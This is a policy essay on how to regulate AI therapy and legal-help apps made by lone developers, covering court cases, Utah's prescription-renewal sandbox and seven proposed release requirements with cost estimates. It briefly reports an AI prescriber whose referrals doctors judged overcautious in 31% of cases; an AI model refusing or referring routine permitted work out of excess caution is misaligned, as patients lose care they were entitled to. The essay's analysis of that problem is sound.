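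Lack of access to care explains only part of this. In the March poll, 65% of users said wanting quick advice was a major reason, while 19% said they couldn't afford a professional and 18% had no regular one or couldn't get an appointment. But cost was a major reason for about a third of users with household incomes under $40,000, and 30% of uninsured people asked AI about their mental health, compared with 14% of insured people. In a larger Gallup survey, reported in HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026), 27% of recent users did not want to pay for a doctor's visit and 14% were unable to.

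For law, the best evidence comes from court files. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies in which detection software flagged AI writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers. The share has risen every year since ChatGPT came out. Detection software makes mistakes, but probably not more of them each year, so mistakes probably don't explain the rise.

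### What licences cost

Economists have criticised professional licensing for decades. Licences make it slower and more expensive to enter a profession, so fewer people enter it and those who do can charge more. Customers who can afford the higher price may get a better practitioner, but the rest get nobody. Existing practitioners benefit from licensing rules and usually lobby for them.

Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas (2023), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, compared states that license an occupation with states that don't. They estimated that licensing raised wages by about 15% and cut employment by more than a quarter. Customers valued the licensed work more highly, but this offset only about 80% of the higher prices. Licensing therefore left customers worse off, though by less than critics often imply. The method can't be used for doctors or lawyers, because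 every state licenses them.

Research on nurse practitioners, who have advanced training but are not doctors, comes closer to medicine. Kleiner and three colleagues found in 2016 that state rules limiting their independence raised the price of a child's check-up by 3% to 16%, with no visible effect on infant deaths or malpractice premiums. But David Chan and Yiqun Chen found in *The Productivity of Professions* (2022) that in emergency departments for American veterans, nurse practitioners' patients stayed 11% longer than doctors' patients and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions in the next month. Less training seems to matter little for a routine check-up but a good deal in an emergency. The anxiety app handles both routine and emergency conversations, often with the same person.

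Rules that require a professional affect software more than they affect people, because the professional's time costs far more than the software. For example, a lawyer's review would make up almost the whole price of the eviction app's draft.

### Ash leaves Illinois

After Illinois reserved therapy for licensed professionals in 2025, Slingshot AI blocked its app Ash there. People who downloaded it saw a message urging them to email their legislators (Shastri, 2025, *People are talking to this AI startup's cartoon panda*). According to the message, "misguided legislation" had banned apps like Ash and left unregulated chatbots "free to cause harm".

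Slingshot was right that the Illinois law leaves a gap. The law restricts people who offer therapy, and OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as therapy, so someone who lost Ash could describe a panic attack to ChatGPT instead. Whether that person was worse off depends on whether Ash is safer, which Slingshot's published study can't show. Slingshot could also have stopped calling Ash therapy. It marketed Ash as "the first AI designed for therapy", according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy*, whereas Earkick dropped the word and kept operating in Illinois.

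Mario Treto, who heads the state's licensing department, told Shastri that therapy is "more than just word exchanges" and requires empathy, clinical judgement and ethical responsibility, which AI can't yet replicate. In a public statement quoted in MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025), he said that people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals". Both remarks are reasons not to call Ash a therapist, but neither addresses Slingshot's complaint about where its users would go next, and nobody seems to have found out where they went.

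Will Rinehart, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, doubted that the state could easily enforce the ban, because a company might avoid it with a disclaimer. Treto told the Daily Herald only that he would look at "the letter of the law".

Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist behind Therabot, made a better objection than Slingshot did. He said Illinois gave developers no clear way to prove that an app is safe and effective. His team's years of testing would therefore count for no more there than the evening the programmer spent on a system prompt.

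### Upsolve and the pastor

Federal courts in New York have spent almost five years on a similar dispute about people instead of software. Debt collectors bring about a quarter of all lawsuits in the state's courts. In 70% to 90% of these cases, according to the Second Circuit's decision in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), the defendant never responds and the collector wins without having to prove anything. The collector can then take money from the person's wages or bank account, even if the debt was never real.

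New York gives people sued over a debt a one-page form with a list of defences to tick. Some are easy to understand ("It is not my debt"), but others involve the statute of limitations, faulty delivery of the court papers or the doctrine of laches. Upsolve, a non-profit that began with a free app for people filing for bankruptcy, wanted to train volunteers to explain the form. One of them, John Udo-Okon, is a pastor in the South Bronx whose parishioners often ask him about these suits. Volunteers would charge nothing, follow a 12-page guide reviewed by consumer-law experts, and give people outside its scope a list of lawyers and legal aid offices.

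Everyone agreed that Upsolve's programme would break New York law, because its volunteers would be giving legal advice to particular people without a licence. Upsolve sued in January 2022, arguing that the ban violated the right to free speech. A trial judge agreed and barred the state from enforcing the ban, which let the programme run. In September 2025 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, threw out that order. It accepted that the advice was speech but held that New York wasn't singling out any message, so the trial court should have used a more lenient test called intermediate scrutiny. Under that test, a rule must serve an important aim without restricting much more speech than the aim requires.

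On March 5, 2026, Judge Lewis Kaplan of the Southern District of New York applied the test and dismissed the suit in *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2026). He asked whether licensing protects people in general when someone advises them on a live lawsuit, not whether Upsolve's volunteers gave good advice. He thought licensing plainly did protect them. Upsolve could put its whole guide online, but a volunteer could not apply the guide to one person's case, because that is where people are most likely to rely on bad advice. Kaplan accepted that New York could have required less training than a law degree, but thought this was the legislature's decision.

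The Supreme Court declined on March 30 to review the appeals court's ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026). Upsolve has since appealed Kaplan's decision, which is still the latest ruling. Shapiro and Burrus, in *Amicus Brief*, describe the main issue in the appeal as whether the state must produce evidence that the advice harms anyone.

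In the Institute for Justice's *Nonprofit Working to Help New Yorkers Fight Debt Collection Lawsuits* (2026), Upsolve's lawyers complain that New Yorkers already get this advice from "bartenders, barbers, and even chatbots". They have a point, since a defendant can photograph the form and ask ChatGPT which boxes to tick, while the pastor with the reviewed guide has to stay silent. Self-interest, which the economists suspect, doesn't explain the opposition very well, because several civil legal aid organisations, which don't charge their clients, sided with the state.

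Under Kaplan's distinction, the eviction app's programmer could publish a guide to New York eviction defences, but could not have the app apply the guide to a particular tenant's notice.

### Results from non-lawyers

Fourteen states and the District of Columbia allow trained non-lawyers to give some legal help, or are preparing to. Alaska began in 2022 with faith leaders, retirees, and staff from shelters and food banks. For domestic violence cases, they take a course with weekly online classes, court observation and a mock trial, according to the Pro Bono Institute's *Community Justice Worker Model in Alaska*. The state bar's governing board then gives each of them a waiver.

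Burnett, Sandefur and Teufel (2025) evaluated the Alaskan programme with money from the legal aid organisation that runs it. According to Sandefur and colleagues' brief, the workers handled more than 1,000 cases, and by the end of 2024 they were taking nearly four for every one that volunteer lawyers took. In 73% of the food benefit cases, the client documented receiving the money. Sandefur and colleagues also report that Delaware's tenant advocates, who work under legal aid organisations, have handled 3,755 housing matters, and that organisations with waivers in Utah provided more than 70,000 services and drew fewer than ten complaints. Veterans who claim benefits with a non-lawyer's help succeed about 35% of the time, roughly as often as those with lawyers.

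These figures are encouraging but weaker evidence than they seem. Only the veterans' figure compares non-lawyers with lawyers, and one group may get more of the harder claims. The other figures have no control group, so some of the clients might have succeeded without help. Complaints are also a poor measure, since a tenant who loses a home because an adviser overlooked a defence may never learn that the defence existed. Still, if trained non-lawyers often made disastrous mistakes, 70,000 services would probably have produced more than ten complaints.

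The people in Alaska and Delaware had no law degree, but they had training, a narrow field and a supervisor. Their results are evidence that a person can be competent without a full licence. The eviction app's programmer has neither a licence nor that kind of competence, so these results don't count for much in the programmer's favour.

### Chiles v. Salazar

The day after the Supreme Court turned Upsolve away, it decided a case about what licensed therapists may say. Colorado bars licensed counsellors from "conversion therapy" with minors, which is any attempt to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor whose therapy consists only of talking, argued that the ban censored her. She won 8–1. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the law "censors speech based on viewpoint", and SCOTUSblog reports that the lower court should therefore have used strict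 scrutiny. Under that test, the state must prove that its rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which it rarely manages. The justices sent the case back and strongly hinted that the ban would fail.

Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, warned that the ruling could undermine states' power to regulate medical care, according to Bloomberg Law's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). A critic in the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* objects that the Court now treats what health professionals say as protected opinion rather than as part of the care they give. The majority itself called the question "a narrow one" (Mauler and Osorio, *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar*, 2026).

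After the ruling, a state defending limits on AI therapy can't simply call talk therapy a medical procedure and conclude that free speech has nothing to do with it. But the Illinois ban depends on who provides the therapy, not on the provider's opinions, so it looks more like New York's licensing law than Colorado's law. The Supreme Court refused Upsolve's petition the day before the ruling. It usually holds back a petition that a pending decision might affect, so the refusal is a slight hint that the justices saw the cases as different. The hint is weak because Kaplan had already dismissed the suit, which was reason enough to refuse.

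Rules about what a chatbot says are more open to First Amendment challenges. If a state required therapy chatbots to express a particular view of gender identity to teenagers, their makers would cite *Chiles* first. Rules against false claims, such as Tennessee's ban on presenting AI as a qualified professional, are safest, because the First Amendment gives little protection to misleading advertising.

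All this assumes that a chatbot's output is speech, which the judge in *Garcia* was not prepared to hold. The programmer could argue instead that the system prompt is the programmer's own speech.

Lower courts have not settled the matter even for human beings. Elizabeth Brokamp, a licensed counsellor in Virginia, lost a challenge to New York's licensing rules in 2023. The Institute for Justice reports that in June 2026 she won a challenge against the District of Columbia, which had barred her from holding online sessions with clients there.

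### Why the rules may still be right

States began to license doctors and lawyers largely because customers can't judge the work, and chatbot users can't either. In the March poll, KFF found that 85% of people who had asked AI about their mental health were at least somewhat satisfied with the answers, but the traveller whose blood clot the AI Doctor put down to jet lag would probably have been satisfied at first too. Someone having a panic attack is especially badly placed to notice that advice is wrong, and telling them that the adviser has no licence doesn't give them the knowledge to check it. New York's ban on practising law without a licence applies even to people who admit that they are not lawyers.

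Bad help can also replace good help. Suppose the anxiety app does a fifth as much good as a therapist. A subscriber with no therapist gains that fifth, while one who gives up a therapist for the app loses the other four fifths. The app does more good than harm only if it attracts more than four people without a therapist for each one it draws away from treatment. If it does half as much good as a therapist, the break-even ratio falls to one to one. Nobody knows the real ratio. KFF found that 58% of people who asked AI about their mental health didn't go on to see a professional, but its figures don't show how many of them would have gone otherwise.

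Organisations can make the same switch for their users. When the National Eating Disorders Association took down its chatbot Tessa in 2023, it was already closing its staffed helpline. The charity denied that the chatbot was a replacement for the helpline, but people who had relied on the helpline were about to lose it.

The last reply is about fairness. Kyle Hillman, who lobbied for the Illinois and Nevada laws through the National Association of Social Workers, accepts that not everyone who feels sad needs a therapist. But he told Shastri that answering a shortage of professionals with "here's a bot" is "such a privileged position" when people are seriously ill. If cheap chatbots become acceptable care for poor people, governments and insurers have less reason to pay for therapists. Hillman may be right even though he speaks for a profession with an interest in the outcome.

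His argument is a stronger case against permanently leaving poorer people with an untested tool than for bans like Illinois's. Uninsured people already use general chatbots for their mental health at twice the rate of insured people, and nobody has tested those chatbots as therapists to the standard he wants.

### A lay builder's app, a general chatbot or nothing

So there are three options for somebody with no professional to turn to, and researchers have compared them only in pieces.

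| Comparison | Mental health | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist app or general chatbot | In one trial of 147 adults, a therapy app did no better than ChatGPT | Specialist research tools matched ChatGPT on accuracy and beat it on sources |
| Specialist app or no help | Therabot beat a waiting list, with clinicians supervising every reply | No known trial |
| General chatbot or no help | ChatGPT beat no chatbot in the same trial of 147 adults | No known trial; its use in court filings is rising, with unknown effects on results |

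Nobody seems to have put a lay builder's product through any of these tests. The specialist tools in the table are poor stand-ins for the anxiety app, because Therabot had a clinical team and the legal products came from established companies. The evidence for general chatbots is less favourable on physical health, since their users did no better than other participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment.

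The argument from unmet need mostly concerns the bottom two rows, but the top row matters more for a lay builder. As long as ChatGPT is free and legal, almost everyone who can download the anxiety app can use ChatGPT instead. The programmer therefore has to offer something better than the model alone, and a reassuring system prompt may not be enough. On present evidence, a subscriber who lost the app and switched to a general chatbot would probably be little worse off.

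The eviction app has a better claim. Much of the trouble people have with chatbots comes from leaving out important facts, and a program that asks for the notice, the date and the state of the repairs can prevent that, even if a lawyer would ask better questions. Going without help is also worse for a tenant. People on Therabot's waiting list improved somewhat with no treatment, whereas a tenant who files no reply will often lose by default. A mediocre draft could still do harm by conceding a point or citing a case that doesn't exist, but for a tenant who would otherwise file nothing, it only has to be better than no reply.

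## What should be required before release?

If a rule shuts down the eviction app, tenants who would otherwise file nothing lose the drafts it gives them. A good requirement therefore has to make a tool safer at a price that someone like the app's programmer could pay. The anxiety app's surplus of about $35,500 a month would cover some checks but not all. There are seven main ideas about what to require, and most could be combined.

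### A licence for the builder

The simplest rule would require anyone releasing a therapy or legal tool to hold the licence they would need to do the same work in person. A state board would check the builder's degree, supervised experience and exam results once, before release. Few people propose exactly this. Illinois law comes close but is stricter, since even a licensed psychologist can't release an independent therapy chatbot there. Apple's rule on dose calculators similarly relies on the type of institution releasing them.

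A doctor would probably not have released the AI Doctor. But clinicians helped to build Tessa, Wysa had years of clinical research behind it, and someone at a medical practice built the open patient database that Brunner found.

To become a counsellor, the programmer would need a master's degree and, in most states, 2,000 to 4,000 hours of supervised work. A programmer building the eviction app would usually need three years of law school. Almost any programmer would give up or look for a licensed partner. Licensing software engineers has not gone well either. The national council of engineering licensing boards introduced an exam for them in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it.

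One objection to requiring a professional licence is that it is evidence of only one part of competence. Supporters can answer that a board can take a licence away, while a programmer whose app is removed can release another next week. That is a good reason to make a licensed person answerable for the product, but that person doesn't have to be the builder.

### A licence for the software

In *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025) propose licensing the AI itself, much as states license doctors. They argue that the FDA's device rules suit software with one narrow task, such as spotting a lesion on a scan, but not a general model, which does too many things. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, sets out what each kind of practitioner would have to show.

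| Stage | Human doctor | Licensed AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before the licence | Accredited degree, national exams, supervised training | Exams in each skill, then a supervised pilot at an accredited centre |
| Scope | Approved services and degree of independence | Approved functions, patient groups and degree of independence |
| Local permission | Each hospital decides which procedures the doctor may perform | Each hospital's AI committee decides, and can switch the model off |
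| Afterwards | Continuing education and periodic tests | Updated tests every year, with reports on results |
| Discipline | State board can fine the doctor or suspend or revoke the licence | Digital board can order fixes or suspend or revoke the licence, and keeps a public list of disciplined models |

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a licensing system for medical AI in the journal JAMA in April 2026. Bergman told Penn LDI that an AI would have to match or beat the median recent candidate on all three stages of the US medical licensing exam, plus any relevant specialist exam. It would then work in a clinic under human review before getting a licence for a defined job there, such as taking histories and recommending next steps. The licence would last one or two years. Congress would create a federal office to run the system, funded by developers' fees, and the office's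 decisions would bind the states.

The exam would screen out few tools, because leading models have outscored the typical medical student since about 2023. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, much of the models' knowledge also failed to reach the people using them. Most of the benefit would come from the supervised period, because it is the only stage at which the AI is used with real patients.

It also matters what gets the licence. Under the Bressman proposal, according to CHLPI, a health law centre at Harvard, the developer gets a licence for the base model. The anxiety app could then run on a licensed model without anyone having examined the programmer's system prompt. Bergman's version is safer here because it licenses a particular AI for a particular setting. He makes the same point about a White House order on reviewing powerful models, which in his view focuses on the model even though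 the clinical risk arises where somebody uses it.

A lone developer could perhaps afford the fee. The FDA, whose funding model Bergman wants to copy, charged $26,067 for a standard 510(k) submission in the 2026 financial year, and a quarter of that to small companies. Finding a clinic willing to supervise the anxiety app would be harder. Neither proposal covers legal tools.

A company can replace its AI model overnight, so the version in use a month after an exam may not be the one that passed. Annual retesting only partly solves this. A licence that lapsed whenever the model or prompt changed would be workable, because software, unlike a doctor, can be retested in full after every update. Retesting would not settle who takes responsibility for the AI's decisions and pays for its errors, a problem raised in a commentary reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation.

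*The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model state bill from the Cicero Institute, would license the company that runs the AI. The institute is a Texas think tank founded by the technology investor Joe Lonsdale. ALEC, a group that circulates model bills among conservative legislators, uses much of the same wording in its *Clinical AI Services Act*. Under the Cicero bill, a company would hold a provisional licence for two years and then get a full one if its results matched those of a careful human professional. If the regulator missed its deadline for a decision, the applicant would automatically get a temporary licence after swearing that it met the minimum requirements.

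The bill also exempts AI that gives patients options about a chronic or non-critical condition and leaves the decision to them. The anxiety app would normally fit this exemption, so its programmer would need no licence. But if a subscriber mentioned chest pain, the app might be advising on a critical condition, and the programmer might need a licence for that reply but not for the one before it.

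### Utah's supervised trial

Utah is already testing something like supervised practice for software. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can waive state rules so that a company can try out an AI product, which is known as a regulatory sandbox. In January 2026 it let Doctronic, one of the "AI doctor" sites that Chu and colleagues found on the open web, start renewing prescriptions.

A patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle and answers questions about side effects, allergies, other drugs and recent tests. The software checks the prescription against a national network's records, then either renews it for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It can renew about 190 drugs, including the antidepressant sertraline and the blood thinner apixaban. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

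The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) requires doctors to check prescription renewals in three phases. For the first 250 patients, doctors check every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. From then on, they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fortune (2026) instead reported that doctors would check the first 250 renewals in each category of drug, which would be a much stricter test.

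Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In most of the disagreements, a second doctor thought the first had been too careful, which brought the share of recommended renewals approved by at least one doctor to 97%. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who considered 31% of these referrals overcautious. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* quotes the state's view that caution is welcome in a new system.

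These are decent results, but Doctronic's own doctors did the grading. The state has since started an independent review. The pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so fewer than 250 patients had been through it unless the state had extended that phase. Even if none of the first 250 came to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three. In about 3% of the renewals the AI recommended, neither doctor was satisfied with the information it had gathered. In the second phase, such patients would get the drug before a doctor reviewed the renewal.

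About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses, though the office thought these were unlikely to harm typical users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

Utah's medical licensing board learned of the pilot only after it began. In an April letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board complained about this and called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal, and said that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch (*DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). But Perrone reported that none of the five people overseeing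 the programme was a doctor (*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). Bressman told Perrone that the state had in effect given "something that is not human a medical license".

Another dispute was whether the AI should have to see the patient's full medical record. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compared the pilot with ordinary prescription renewals, which doctors often make after a limited review. That comparison is fair, but it's an odd standard for a new system that could easily be held to a better one. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a later presentation to the board, lists changes to the pilot that include stronger records requirements and the removal of one drug. The state and the board now have a joint working group, and the state has asked the board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

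Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, raises a more lasting objection in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). She worries that a company could win approval for a modest tool and then change it substantially with much less scrutiny, a problem known as scope creep. Cass's upgrade of Tessa was an example. Utah's contract offers some protection because Doctronic can't extend the service without written approval and the state can cancel at any time. But the contract covers only prescription renewals, so these checks don't apply to Doctronic's general health chatbot, which the company says serves tens of thousands of people a day.

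A trial like this would probably have stopped the AI Doctor, because a physician reading its first 250 conversations would have found one with somebody who had chest pain. The anxiety app couldn't afford such a trial. Its first 250 subscribers would send 50,000 messages and bring in $2,500 a month, while a reviewer on duty at all hours would cost about $36,500 a month. The eviction app could afford it much more easily, since a lawyer's check costs about $50 a draft. The programmer would pay $62,500 for the first 1,250 tenants if he used Utah's numbers. After that, checking 5% to 10% of drafts would add $2.50 to $5 to the price of each.

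Utah has also accepted a mental health product into its programme. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions an earlier agreement with ElizaChat for an app that schools can offer to teenagers. Schools can pay for supervision that an individual subscriber can't afford.

### A named person who answers for the product

Under this proposal, every high-stakes tool would have a qualified person who approves its release and remains responsible for it. That person would check the test results and system prompt before release, read a sample of conversations afterwards, and have the power to stop the service.

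EU law requires every maker of a medical device to have a "person responsible for regulatory compliance". This person makes sure that the company checks each device before release, keeps its technical documents up to date, monitors the product and reports serious incidents. They need either four years' experience in device regulation or quality management, or one year's experience and a degree in law, medicine, pharmacy, engineering or another relevant science. The company may not penalise them for doing the job properly. A firm with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million doesn't have to employ the person, but must have one "permanently and continuously" available, usually under a contract.

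Even a one-person company could meet that condition. But the post requires a qualification in regulation, so an engineer who had never worked with patients could fill it for the anxiety app.

American lawyers have a more personal duty. Under Rule 5.3 of the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, a lawyer who supervises non-lawyers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their conduct is compatible with the lawyer's professional obligations. Lawyers who order or approve a helper's misconduct, or who learn of it in time to limit the damage and do nothing, are responsible as if they had done it themselves. The association applied this duty to generative AI in a 2024 ethics opinion. A lawyer supervising the eviction app would not have to read every draft, but would risk their licence by ignoring a fault they knew about.

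The ideal person would know the field and bear personal risk, as the lawyer does, and be protected from a boss who wants to launch, as the EU officer is. Such a person at NEDA might have insisted on testing Cass's upgrade before Maxwell found the fault. At $150 an hour, a psychologist working one day a week would cost the anxiety app about $5,200 a month, or 15% of what it has left. The eviction app also faces a legal obstacle, since most states don't let lawyers practise through a company that non-lawyers own. Utah has relaxed this rule in a separate sandbox for legal services. That sandbox has never required a compliance lawyer, and the Utah Supreme Court's Ad Hoc Committee on Regulatory Reform recently had to correct a report to make this clear, according to its *AI/Legal Tech Meeting Minutes* (2026).

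The danger is that professionals will sell their signatures, with one psychologist signing for fifty apps. Some recent rules would make this easier. Utah agreed not to discipline doctors who are merely the named prescriber on Doctronic's renewals and never deal with the patient. The Cicero Institute's bill requires a medical director for the more independent kinds of AI, but holding that position doesn't in itself make someone liable for what the AI does. Regulators could limit how many products one person signs for, require a log of what they read and changed, and leave ordinary professional discipline in force, so that a psychologist who could lose their livelihood has good reason to read the transcripts.

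### A pass mark on independent tests

An independent laboratory could test a tool on a hidden set of conversations before release and after each change of model or prompt, and publish whether the tool passed. Bergman's exam is one version of this. The Cicero Institute would let a state accept an outside body's certificate that a tool meets its benchmarks.

Testing would have caught many of the known failures cheaply, including those of the AI Doctor and DoNotPay's assault feature. If the lab had repeated its tests after updates, it would probably have caught Tessa's dieting advice too. Testing would not reveal that a user was deteriorating over three months, which worried Yara's founder.

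A clinician would need 25 hours to judge 300 test conversations about suicide for the anxiety app, which would cost $3,750 at $150 an hour. Four rounds a year would cost $15,000, about 4% of the app's annual surplus. Testing the eviction app requires a lawyer's knowledge of each state's law, so the programmer might sensibly release it in one state first.

Somebody still has to choose the pass mark. The Cicero Institute's standard is the performance of a careful human in the same specialty, but nobody has good figures for how often therapists miss a suicidal client. Utah's contract lists what Doctronic will measure, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no figure that the company must reach before moving to the next phase.

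Developers will also tune their products to the tests. Testers can make this harder by keeping the questions secret and changing them often. But invented patients don't behave like real ones, as Bean and colleagues found, so a product that passes should get only a small, monitored release. Even a low passing standard would keep out the worst products.

### Compulsory insurance or a bond

The Cicero Institute's bill would require malpractice cover in line with a human specialist's, such as $1 million per claim and $3 million in total. It would also require a bond of at least $50,000, which a guarantor promises to pay if the company fails. The state would check both before issuing a licence. Doctronic already has a malpractice policy covering its AI, according to Fortune, though Utah's contract required only "financial resources" and didn't mention insurance.

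With a $1 million policy that covered the injury, the Florida subscriber whose embolism the anxiety app mistook for panic would collect her full $800,000 from the company's insurer and the model provider, instead of $240,000. The bill also requires cover to continue after the company closes, for the time limit on malpractice suits plus one year. But it caps damages for pain and suffering during the trial period, so she might be owed less than $800,000.

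Richard Anderson, who heads a large malpractice insurer, told Medical Economics in *When AI practices medicine, who gets sued?* that there is almost no precedent for holding AI accountable. Insurers can't easily price a risk without past claims. Mello told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not worked out whether Doctronic would be responsible in the way that a prescribing doctor is. If insurers refuse to cover AI tools or charge very high premiums, requiring insurance would in effect ban the tools without a legislature having voted to do so.

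A few insurers already sell such policies, and a legal duty to buy them would give others a reason to start. A bond is also easier to get, because the guarantor's loss is capped. It might cost the programmer between $500 and a few thousand dollars a year. But a $50,000 bond would cover less than a tenth of the $600,000 that the company owed the subscriber. The programmer might call the requirement unfair because most states don't make lawyers carry malpractice insurance, but lawyers, unlike the programmer, have licences they can lose.

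### Checks by the model provider

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could refuse to serve a therapy or legal app until its developer had proved their identity, named a qualified reviewer and submitted test results. Anthropic already verifies some customers in cybersecurity and biology. No prominent campaign supports this idea, although it would be the least burdensome. A developer who already had a reviewer and test results would need perhaps an afternoon to submit the information.

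The AI Doctor ran on GPT-4, so OpenAI could have refused it access to the model before anyone downloaded it. Such checks by the model provider would do less to protect users from leaked data or a company closing without warning, unless the provider asked about those risks too.

A developer who fails the check can switch to a model with downloadable weights, such as Llama, which nobody will stop them from using. Switching would take some effort and might mean using a weaker model, which would often deter careless developers but not determined ones. The companies selling access to models would also be judging their own competitors, though published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that problem. A law that bound all these companies would stop developers from seeking out the one with the laxest check, but it could not control models that people had already downloaded.

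### Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert's middle course

Freyer and colleagues look for a position between people who think existing rules stifle useful products and people who think language models should have no role in medical decisions. Most of their recommendations concern the product. Its maker should define a narrow purpose, block answers outside it, and avoid models whose providers don't allow medical use. The output should be brief and refer to sources such as clinical guidelines. Tests should measure how well people do with the tool, not how well the tool does alone. Bean and colleagues' experiment supports this recommendation. Where possible, the model should run on a hospital's computers or the user's device, so that patients' data stays there.

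They also want the team as a whole, not the founder personally, to cover all the relevant kinds of expertise throughout the product's life. They suggest that regulators offer sandboxes and a voluntary route to approval with more flexible rules for new kinds of device. Regulators could leave low-risk products alone, but should use their existing powers to remove unsafe ones without waiting for better rules.

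These recommendations are sensible, and the last is the most urgent, since a developer who ignores current law won't obey new rules either. Freyer and colleagues found no sign in early 2025 that the EU or the United States had enforced device rules against these products. But some of the recommendations conflict for a lone developer. A health professional is supposed to make the final decision, which would rule out the anxiety app as it stands, yet regulators may also overlook low-risk tools, and the developer would describe the app as one. Gilbert has consulting ties to several digital health companies and holds share options in one of them, Ada Health, which makes a symptom checker. Stricter enforcement against careless rivals would benefit such a company, though that doesn't make the argument wrong.

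### What legitimacy requires

Even if the anxiety app passed every test, its subscribers could still fairly complain if they didn't know who ran it, or if it disappeared overnight with their conversations. In *LAAF*, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) reviewed 122 studies and concluded that products built on language models routinely lack a named person accountable for them, a record of how the software produced an answer, and a way to get errors corrected.

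Users should be able to find the real name and address of the person or company releasing the tool. That person or company should have to respond to users, so registering a company is not enough if nobody reads its mail.

The maker also has to describe the tool honestly. At a minimum, it must say that the tool is a machine. Subscribers would also want to know that no psychologist reads their messages, that nobody has tested the app on people with severe depression, and which company's model receives what they type. Utah requires Doctronic to give patients its name and contact details, and to tell them that they are talking to AI and exactly how it will use and share their data. Doctronic also needs permission to mention the state agreement in its advertising, which stops it from presenting a trial as an endorsement.

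People need a way to complain to someone other than the tool's maker. Doctronic must give patients a phone number or web address for complaints to the state. Complaints are only useful if someone can reconstruct what happened, so the Cicero Institute's bill would require a company to keep each version of its software for two years, including the instructions it gives the model. For the anxiety app, this means saving old system prompts, which takes little effort.

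Developers are most likely to skip the closing plan. Earkick and Youper left the app stores without telling their users where to go. The Cicero Institute's bill requires an approved plan that names someone to take over patients' records within 72 hours, and money set aside for the transfer. The developer of a small app could give users the same notice and referrals that retiring therapists give, and keep enough cash in reserve to run the model for a last month, about $7,000 for the anxiety app.

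None of this needs a psychologist or a lawyer, and the programmer could arrange most of it in a week. So there's little excuse for waiving it, however small or harmless the product seems.

### Scores for the two apps

The table scores each proposal from 0 to 3 on how well it protects users, and separately on how affordable it is for a lone developer. The scores are rough judgements based on the cases and costs above.

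| Proposal | Anxiety app: protection | Anxiety app: affordability | Eviction app: protection | Eviction app: affordability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the builder | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Licence for the software | 3, if it covers the prompt | 0 | None proposed | None proposed |
| Named qualified person | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Independent tests | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Supervised trial | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
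| Insurance or bond | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Provider checks | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Insurance scores low on protection because it mostly pays people after they are hurt, although an insurer that requires test results may also prevent some injuries. The supervised trial would be affordable for the anxiety app if reviewers read conversations the next day instead of before each reply, but next-day review would be much less useful in an emergency.

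### Requirements that rise with the stakes

The requirements should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could catch it in time, so a web page about breathing exercises should not have to meet all seven.

| What the tool does | Examples | What to require |
|---|---|---|
| Gives general information | A guide to eviction law, a breathing exercise | A real name, honest description, complaints route and closing plan |
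| Advises one person, where mistakes are easy to undo | Sleep advice, a letter asking for repairs | The above, plus a security check and basic tests |
| Advises one person, where mistakes can cost health or a home | Replies about panic attacks, answers to eviction notices | The above, plus a named qualified person, independent tests, insurance or a bond, and a provider check |
| Acts without a person checking first | Renewing prescriptions, filing court papers | The above, plus a supervised trial and a licence for the product |

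The anxiety app and the eviction app both belong in the third row. Renaming the anxiety app a stress companion would not change its row, because anxious people would still tell it about their chest pain. The eviction app would move to the fourth row if it filed its own drafts. A conversation about suicide leaves the user free to ignore the advice or call somebody else in a way that a prescription renewal does not, even though the renewal may look less risky.

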